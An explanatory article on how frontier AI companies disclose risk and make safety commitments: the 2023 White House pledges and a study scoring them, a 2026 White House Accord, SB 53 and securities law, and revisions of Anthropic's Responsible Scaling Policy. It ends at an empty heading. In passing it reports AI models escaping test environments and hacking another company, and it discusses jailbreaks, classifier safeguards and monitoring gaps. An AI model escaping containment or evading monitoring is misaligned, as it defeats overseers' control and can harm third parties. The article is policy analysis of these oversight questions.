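# Risk disclosure and safety commitments by frontier AI companies

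## What AI companies say about risk, and what gives a statement force

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about how their products might cause mass death or enormous damage, and how they intend to prevent it. Some of these statements are legally binding and others don't commit the company to anything, but a reader often cannot tell which is which from the wording.

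In late 2026 the leading American developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of Grok. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, thanks largely to its early focus on business customers, but said the lead could be fleeting. New models arrive quickly, and a single July newsletter, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered releases from OpenAI, SpaceX and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a frontier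 model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" developer as one with revenue above $500 million a year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### The kinds of statement

The least binding kind is the voluntary pledge, a public promise that no law requires and that carries no penalty if broken. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight such promises to the White House, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) states that the companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

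A safety framework is longer and more specific. It is a company's published policy on how it will test for, limit and make decisions about severe risks from its models, and it usually names capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, NAVER and G42.

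Companies publish a system card with each major model, reporting on its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it explains whether it considers it acceptable to keep developing and deploying its systems. Companies write incident reports after a model has caused or nearly caused harm, or has acted outside its permitted limits. They make some of these reports public and send others only to a regulator.

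Securities filings are new to this list. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed a Form S-1, the document a company submits to the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. The form includes risk factors, which are passages describing what could reduce the value of the shares. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public.

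The remaining statements are product safety claims, which appear in advertisements, on product pages and in customer terms, and the warnings that executives give in interviews, essays and testimony. In May 2023, for example, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such a warning can be sincere without committing the speaker's company to anything.

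### Disclosure, commitment and outcome

A disclosure describes how things are, such as a model's score on a test of how much it can help with biological weapons. A commitment describes what the company will do, such as adding safeguards before release if the score passes a certain level. An outcome is what then happened, such as a delayed release, a completed test or an incident. Outsiders can, in principle, check outcomes.

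People often confuse commitments with descriptions of what a company does or might do, and the documents make this easy. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic writes that it "will implement additional safeguards" when models reach certain thresholds, which is a commitment. It introduces its list of risk assessment methods with "we may employ the following techniques", which is hardly a commitment. But it then describes the methods in the present tense, as though they were settled practice, so a hurried reader will think Anthropic has promised to use all nine.

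Rankings can also blur the distinction between a company's conduct and its commitments and disclosures. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reported that seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, and that Anthropic ranked first, leading in five of six domains. That grade rests partly on published frameworks and transparency, which are commitments and disclosures. The same panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", which concern conduct. A top rank is also relative, and AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) described the industry as a whole as failing to deal with "existential" threats.

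Most disputes begin over a gap between what a company committed to and what it did. OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released models without publishing them, according to Forlini (2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether anyone can act on such a gap depends on what backs the commitment.

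### What can stand behind a promise

A statute can require a company to publish a statement, be truthful in it and do what it promised. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and prohibits them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have also enacted.

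Consumer-protection law prohibits deception in business, even where no AI statute exists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer in a material way (*FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation*, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). State attorneys general have very similar powers.

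Securities law likewise protects investors, since both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and shareholders can sue a company that misleads the market. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than double the number in 2023.

A company can write a public purpose into its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance leaves directors a lot of discretion, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it.

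A contract has force because the other party can sue for breach, but its scope is narrow. The customer terms that Anthropic lists among its commitments cover ownership of outputs, confidentiality and the use of data for training. These terms concern the customer's own affairs, and a third party harmed by a model could not normally enforce them.

Reputation can give a statement force without a court. Staff can resign in public, customers can leave, and voters can press for laws. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). But this pressure depends on somebody noticing when a company weakens its commitments, and *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Here & Now, 2026) described leading companies as having "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols.

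*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several AI governance arrangements and gives voluntary commitments some of its lowest ratings, mainly because companies need not justify their safety decisions to any forum, can revise their promises on their own, and face competitive pressure to do so. This criticism seems right about the White House pledges. It is less accurate for safety frameworks since January 2026, when California began requiring companies to comply with them.

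### Material statements and puffery

Many of these cases depend on two legal terms. One is "material", which describes a fact or claim important enough that a reasonable investor or consumer would take it into account. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian and dragged her roughly 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. Someone deciding whether to hold GM shares would have wanted to know about the dragging, especially after California suspended Cruise's permit.

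Puffery is praise so vague that nobody could prove it false, and courts generally do not hold a company liable for it. Anthropic's website advertises "AI research and products that put safety at the frontier", and a court would probably treat that as puffery. The claim that Risk Reports appear every three to six months is different because anyone can check it against the publication dates.

Technical terms can make a company's statement specific enough to sue over. Investors sued over Cruise, whose cars executives had described both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy", and in March 2025 a federal court allowed key claims to proceed. The court dismissed the complaint about "fully driverless" because investors would have taken it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. It let the complaint about "Level 4" go forward because an engineering standard defines the term,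 so the court could check the statement against it. Frontier AI now has legally defined terms too. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so a company that tells the public it has "catastrophic risk" under control may have made a claim a court can check. Pao and colleagues, who advise companies, conclude that plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements. This is sound advice for a company facing a lawsuit, but following it gives the public vaguer statements.

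### One sentence in four places

A company might say "we will not release a model above this danger level without these safeguards" and later release such a model without them.

If the sentence appeared in a blog post, the FTC and state attorneys general would be the most likely to act. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's response to the 2023 pledges, argues that a promise in a blog post or at a public event counts as a promise to consumers. There is decent precedent, since the FTC has brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary data-privacy programs. But the agency would have to show that the promise was material to consumers, and a person choosing a chatbot may never think about the biological-weapons thresholds for releasing a model. It is also uncertain whether the FTC would want to bring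 such a case. Its proposed AI policy of July 2026, which Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes, is about companies secretly steering their models' outputs, not about broken safety pledges. California's ban on false statements may also reach the blog post, since it covers statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. But a promise honestly meant and later abandoned was not obviously false when the company made it, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

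When a company breaches a framework covered by SB 53, the breach itself is the violation, and nobody has to prove that anyone was misled. The state Attorney General can sue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains; customers, rivals and injured people cannot sue under the statute, though employees who report a breach have some protection. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

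The company can also change the sentence before it acts, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whether the statute applies also depends on which document contains the sentence. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it designates for SB 53, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. On Anthropic's reading, SB 53 would cover the sentence in the compliance framework but not in the scaling policy, though the statute defines a framework broadly enough that the Attorney General might disagree.

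Only the SEC and investors who bought the shares can act on a statement in a prospectus. They would have to show that the company misled investors, for instance by describing safeguards it had already decided to drop when it filed. Investors suing for damages must also show a loss, and they have none if the unsafe release sells well and nothing goes wrong. Securities law gives no claim to the people the model might hurt unless they own stock. Chakravorti (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else.

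The FTC and state attorneys general can act against a deceptive advertisement, and in many states customers can sue too. Materiality is much easier to show than with the blog post, because the company chose the claim to sell the product. The FTC also judges an advertisement by its net impression on an ordinary consumer, so qualifications in small type may not help. An advertiser who knows this will use a phrase like "built with safety in mind", which is vague enough to count as puffery.

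### Why companies say more than they must, or less

AI companies are open about risk partly for commercial reasons. Business customers want evidence before they hand over sensitive work, and Anthropic lists an international certification of its AI management among its risk measures. Recruitment is probably another reason, since safety researchers are scarce and some care a great deal about what their employer has promised. The evidence for this is indirect. The public resignations of February 2026 suggest that such people will leave over safety, but they don't show that disclosure attracts them.

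The influence on regulation is easier to document. Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework while states were debating their bills, and CSIS notes that the company explicitly intended it to inform legislators. SB 53's preamble cites the frameworks that developers had already adopted as industry best practice. Bills close to existing practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. A company that publishes early can therefore end up with a law it already complies with. It can also leave things out of the template. CSIS, for example, was surprised to find no security measures in Anthropic's proposal. Companies also change position under pressure. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models escaped testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53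 after the hack*).

But liability gives companies a reason to disclose less, because a plaintiff can later compare every published detail with events. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk encourages companies to avoid the subject. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators softened the rule before passing it by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. Companies also can't stay silent in the documents that the law requires, so the argument is stronger for interviews and blog posts, where they can. In a prospectus, companies have the opposite incentive, because investors can hardly claim that a company hid a risk it spelled out. A company's lawyers may therefore want it to say less about catastrophe on its blog and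 more in its S-1. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) found that the company's filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies also have competitive and security reasons to withhold information. A detailed test report can show rivals how a model works, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, can help someone steal them. SB 53 allows redactions on both grounds. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, so far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. The public still has to take the company's word for which reason applied to a given redaction. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, accepts that companies must produce most of the evidence because they hold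 much of the relevant expertise, and argues that government bodies should therefore be able to check it. Some of that checking will not be public, because developers send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

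## Voluntary pledges at the White House, 2023 and 2026

US President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety pledges from AI companies in 2023, and President Donald Trump did the same in 2026. Neither pledge carries a penalty for breaking it. Researchers have already looked for evidence that companies kept the 2023 pledge, and their findings are a useful guide to the 2026 one.

### The eight commitments of 2023

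Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, using both staff and outside experts;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
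3. protect the weights of unreleased models against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar markers for AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses;
7. do research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

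In the July text, these promises covered only new models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed behind its rivals might never have released a model that counted. The September text closed this gap by covering new models more powerful than the company's own best model.

Some of the promises are easy to check, such as paying rewards for reports of flaws in AI systems and publishing reports on new models. Others are specific but hard to check from outside. For example, companies agreed to set up a "robust insider threat detection program", but only people inside a company would know whether it exists. The seventh commitment is too vague to check, since it includes "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without any indication of how much would be enough. None of the eight has a deadline. The watermarking promise applies only to systems that a company introduces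 after it has developed the watermark, so a company that is slow to develop one can keep releasing systems that produce unmarked images until then.

### How the companies scored

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford tried to monitor them using public documents, and scored all sixteen companies.

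The researchers first turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. The red-teaming promise became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks the text lists. The researchers then collected what each company had itself published by December 31, 2024, leaving out leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. A company earned a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and zero if the documents fell short or the researchers found none.

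Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, because two people scoring by coin flip would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which is evidence that the promises are hard to check.

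The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four.

| Signed in | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

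The July 2023 group had slightly longer to publish evidence than the September group, but both had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score may be weak evidence that the pledge changed anything, since a company can score well by continuing what it did before.

The six highest scorers are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. Membership itself explains a little of this gap, because one of the 30 points was for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks, and companies received it largely for being members.

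The scores differ even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 100% (14 companies) | 0% (Apple) |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% (Anthropic) | 14% (Apple) |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 100% (Google) | 25% (4 companies) |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 25% (6 companies) |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% (Anthropic, OpenAI) | 0% (6 companies) |
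| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% (6 companies) | 0% (5 companies, including Anthropic) |
| Rewards for outside reports | 34% | 100% (Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI) | 0% (8 companies) |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% or 100% | 0% (10 or 11 companies) |

The last row has two sets of figures because the study's text gives Palantir zero for weight security, while its table of scores gives the company full marks. If the text is right, Palantir's overall score is 37% rather than 47%, but weight security ranks last either way.

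Watermarking ranks first mainly because of a scoring rule. Half of the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark, but they still received all four watermarking points, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 83.9%, still the best result for any commitment.

On individual indicators, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to market them, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported the safety evaluations they had done. Eight had public evidence of red-teaming by outsiders. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

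### Disclosure or conduct?

The scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, and the study cannot separate the two. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero, the same score as a company that leaves them unprotected.

Wang and colleagues accept that companies may be keeping promises without publishing the evidence, and that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. They still score only public evidence, for several reasons. The companies made and publicized these commitments openly, and had spoken in favor of transparency. Using only the companies' own publications is also fair in that each company controls its score by deciding what to release. And although a full account of weight security could help a thief, each indicator on that subject was met by at least one company, so the others could probably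 say more without harm.

This is a good defense of the scores as a measure of accountability, but not of compliance, and a zero is best read as "no public evidence". The objection mostly fails for public reporting, though, because the companies had promised to publish. If a report is missing, the company didn't do what it promised, at least for models that the promise covered. The 64% average for public reporting is probably the study's most solid finding about whether companies kept their promises.

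The objection is strongest for the promise to share information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, because both had agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Other companies may have briefed officials privately. The government would know whether they had, and it could have checked this promise without any company publishing anything, if the White House had assigned someone to do so.

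Scores can also be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though nobody can detect child sexual exploitation in messages that its platforms encrypt end to end. Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Elsewhere they were stricter than the companies. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program as fulfilling a commitment, but it got no point because it did not specify that the program covered its AI systems.

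In 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, asked the first seven signers what they had done, and six replied. Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and outside reporting. Wang and colleagues, who used a different method, say these findings largely agree with their own. But both methods depend on what companies chose to disclose.

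The study ends with three recommendations for future pledges. Pledges should specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The promises should fit each company's business, because it makes little sense to ask a company that hardly develops models to guard model weights. Companies should also have to report publicly on what they did, for example six months after signing. The next White House pledge followed very little of this advice.

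### The Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The accord's title overstates its contents, because "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

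Five of the six companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and the sixth, xAI, had joined a separate set of pledges at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Microsoft and Amazon, which both scored well above average in the 2025 study, are not among the signers.

The Accord is one page of text and one of signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and they should stop models from hacking or getting into other systems in unintended ways.
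2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking was timely because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but the signers committed to them regardless.

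There was also political pressure, with congressional elections five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

The September text had no deadlines and no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

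### Supporters and critics

The administration defends the Accord by arguing that cooperation works better than regulation. Vice President JD Vance praised this approach on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the document to a constitution. His AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Huang argued that companies earn trust through safety. Amodei, who has pressed for slower development, signed but called the Accord only "a start".

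Wang and colleagues had earlier made a fuller argument for voluntary measures than any of these remarks. They argued that such measures let companies try different methods and aim at something other than minimizing their legal risk. That matters for auditing AI, where nobody yet knows which methods work best and a law passed too soon could lock in a poor one.

Critics mostly objected to how much the Accord leaves to the companies. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Safety advocates pointed out that a morally binding promise is not enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

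The most detailed criticism concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the biggest risks, and still truthfully announce a favorable independent assessment. The outside party could be an accounting firm with a checklist or an evaluator embedded in the company with access to its staff and systems, and the two would find very different things. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it. But the gap is real, and it matters more than the missing penalties, because penalties for failing an audit have no effect if the audit is too narrow to find problems.

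### Steps since the signing

Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name an official to lead AI policy. Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

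The first deadlines came in December, when the six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported on December 6 in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These dates improve on the September text. From January 1, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company with no answer will have missed a deadline. The 2023 commitments had no deadlines to miss. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, well before any audit is complete.

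### The two pledges compared

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests or monitors the models? | Staff and outside experts, for major new releases | Staff, during training and deployment |
| Who checks that the company does what it promised? | Nobody | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| By when? | No dates | No dates in September; in December, auditors by December 31 and January dates for standards and board reviews |
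| Who receives the findings? | The public, through reports on new models | The board committee |
| What happens if the company falls short? | No stated consequence | The internal team and the board committee should see that the company fixes the problem; no stated penalty |

The Accord provides clearly stronger oversight than the 2023 pledges, which called for outside experts to examine models but not for anyone to examine the companies. The Accord also covers training, when a model can already do damage if it escapes its test environment, whereas the 2023 testing pledge applied to public releases.

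The 2023 commitments are stronger on disclosure than the Accord, whose four layers send findings up to the board but don't involve telling the public. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses a quarter of its models' attempts to reach the internet. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes it. If the committee postpones the fix until after the next release, the company faces no stated consequence, and outsiders may never hear about the finding. Anyone repeating the 2025 study on the Accord could check whether each company had an auditor and a suitable committee, but would struggle to find out whether either had made a difference.

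The 2023 and 2026 pledges are almost equally weak on consequences for companies that break them. Consumer-protection law might apply to a breach of either one, though with the same difficulties of proof as for any safety pledge. Otherwise, a "morally binding" promise to the president depends on the president objecting when a company breaks it. The Straits Times reported that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, and that Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. These donations are a reason to want someone else to check compliance as well, though they don't show that the White House would overlook a breach.

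## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its revisions

Anthropic's current safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is 21 pages long, compared with one page for the Accord. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September and has revised it eight times since. For more than two years, the policy was based on a promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic made that promise conditional.

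### How a safety framework works

A company starts its safety framework by naming a danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks, which most often name help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Biological weapons are the clearest example, because Anthropic has both defined a threshold for them and put working safeguards in place.

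Anthropic then sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One threshold in its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model helps novices. Anthropic also checked how well the model answered a public set of biology questions and how much of the work of acquiring a pathogen it could automate. None of these tests produces a yes-or-no result. A novice who writes a better plan has not made a weapon, so someone has to judge whether the model's help was "significant".

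Judging whether a model "helps" also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Anthropic uses the best models of 2023 as the baseline for a higher threshold on novel weapons. The choice matters a lot because a company that compared each model with the previous year's would find that every new one added little.

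If a model crosses the basic weapons threshold, Anthropic applies a set of protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI systems called classifiers screen conversations and block dangerous ones, though trusted users can get exemptions. Staff and paid outsiders look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around the blocks. Security controls make the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the decision only when Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

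In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Under the policy, this uncertainty was enough to apply the protections, even though Anthropic had not shown that the model had crossed the threshold.

### The versions of 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published version 1.0 of its policy on September 19, 2023. It defined safety levels modeled on those of laboratories that handle pathogens, and committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) restates this commitment as a public promise not to train or release any potentially catastrophic model until safeguards made the risk acceptable. The first version also set numerical requirements, such as testing every three months and leaving a sixfold margin of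 computing power between a model that passed and one that might be dangerous.

Anthropic released version 2.0 on October 15, 2024, a week before an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept the promise to hold models back but loosened many of the procedures around it. The testing interval grew to six months, and informal estimates replaced the sixfold margin. A model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own now triggered further checks instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic said that frequent deadlines had crowded out better testing and that nobody yet knew how to calculate a reliable margin. The new version also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

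Anthropic published version 2.0 with an unusually frank list of the ways it had fallen short of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and changed a set of autonomy tests without updating the policy. Some tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area had not been designed around the sixfold margin. These lapses were small, but in three of the four cases Anthropic's response included changing the policy's wording. This is a small example of critics' worry that a company will respond to a missed requirement by rewriting it, though a rule that makes testing worse ought to change.

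On March 31, 2025, five weeks after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic published version 2.1 of the policy. It added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs and split the AI research threshold in two. The lower one, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate entry-level research work, and the upper one covered models that could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. Under that promise, the tests for the next level would have been due seven weeks later, when Anthropic released Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

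Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, eight days before the release of Opus 4. It removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the weights, from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. This is plausible for the weapons threshold, but the company still narrowed its security standard shortly before it first had to say that a new model met it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in version 2.2, opens with the same main commitment as the 2024 text.

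### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. The earlier promise covered Anthropic's own models, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 has two columns of safeguards for each threshold. The first lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies, and the second lists what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the safeguards in the second column "unilaterally".

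For the basic weapons threshold the columns nearly coincide, and Anthropic expects to satisfy both. They come apart where AI can dramatically accelerate AI research. There, the industry column calls for a strong argument on three points: that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the models, that no insider could either, up to and including the chief executive, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one on their own. The company column lists five projects:

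- ambitious research on security;
- central logs of all critical development work, which AI would search for threats;
- systematic tests of the models' behavior and goals;
- an internal team that finds more jailbreaks than all the participants in its rewards program together;
- published reports on all of this, with outside review.

These are worthwhile, but they are mostly activities, and Anthropic could carry out all five while a determined state could still steal its models.

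An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to pause. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay ends when Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or when it loses its lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, and its own protections are worse than theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

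The commitments to delay leave out the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Clear evidence of a safe lead is hard to get when the leading companies are only months apart, and a single careless competitor cancels the other commitment. In that situation, Anthropic has not promised to stop. On April 2, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic can still pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can.

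Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which must weigh the risks of Anthropic's models against their benefits. If a report covers models past the AI research threshold and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that readers can't judge its conclusion, an outside party must review it in full. If Anthropic relies on rivals' behavior to justify going ahead, it must publish its comparison with them. Version 3.2 gave the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers and to request reviews of its own. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic meets most of these duties more easily than they could have checked whether a risk was "acceptable".

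The rewrite also created a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". Even so, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its jailbreak-finding goal on October 6, almost three months early, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged the result.

### Did Anthropic rewrite the promise as it began to bind?

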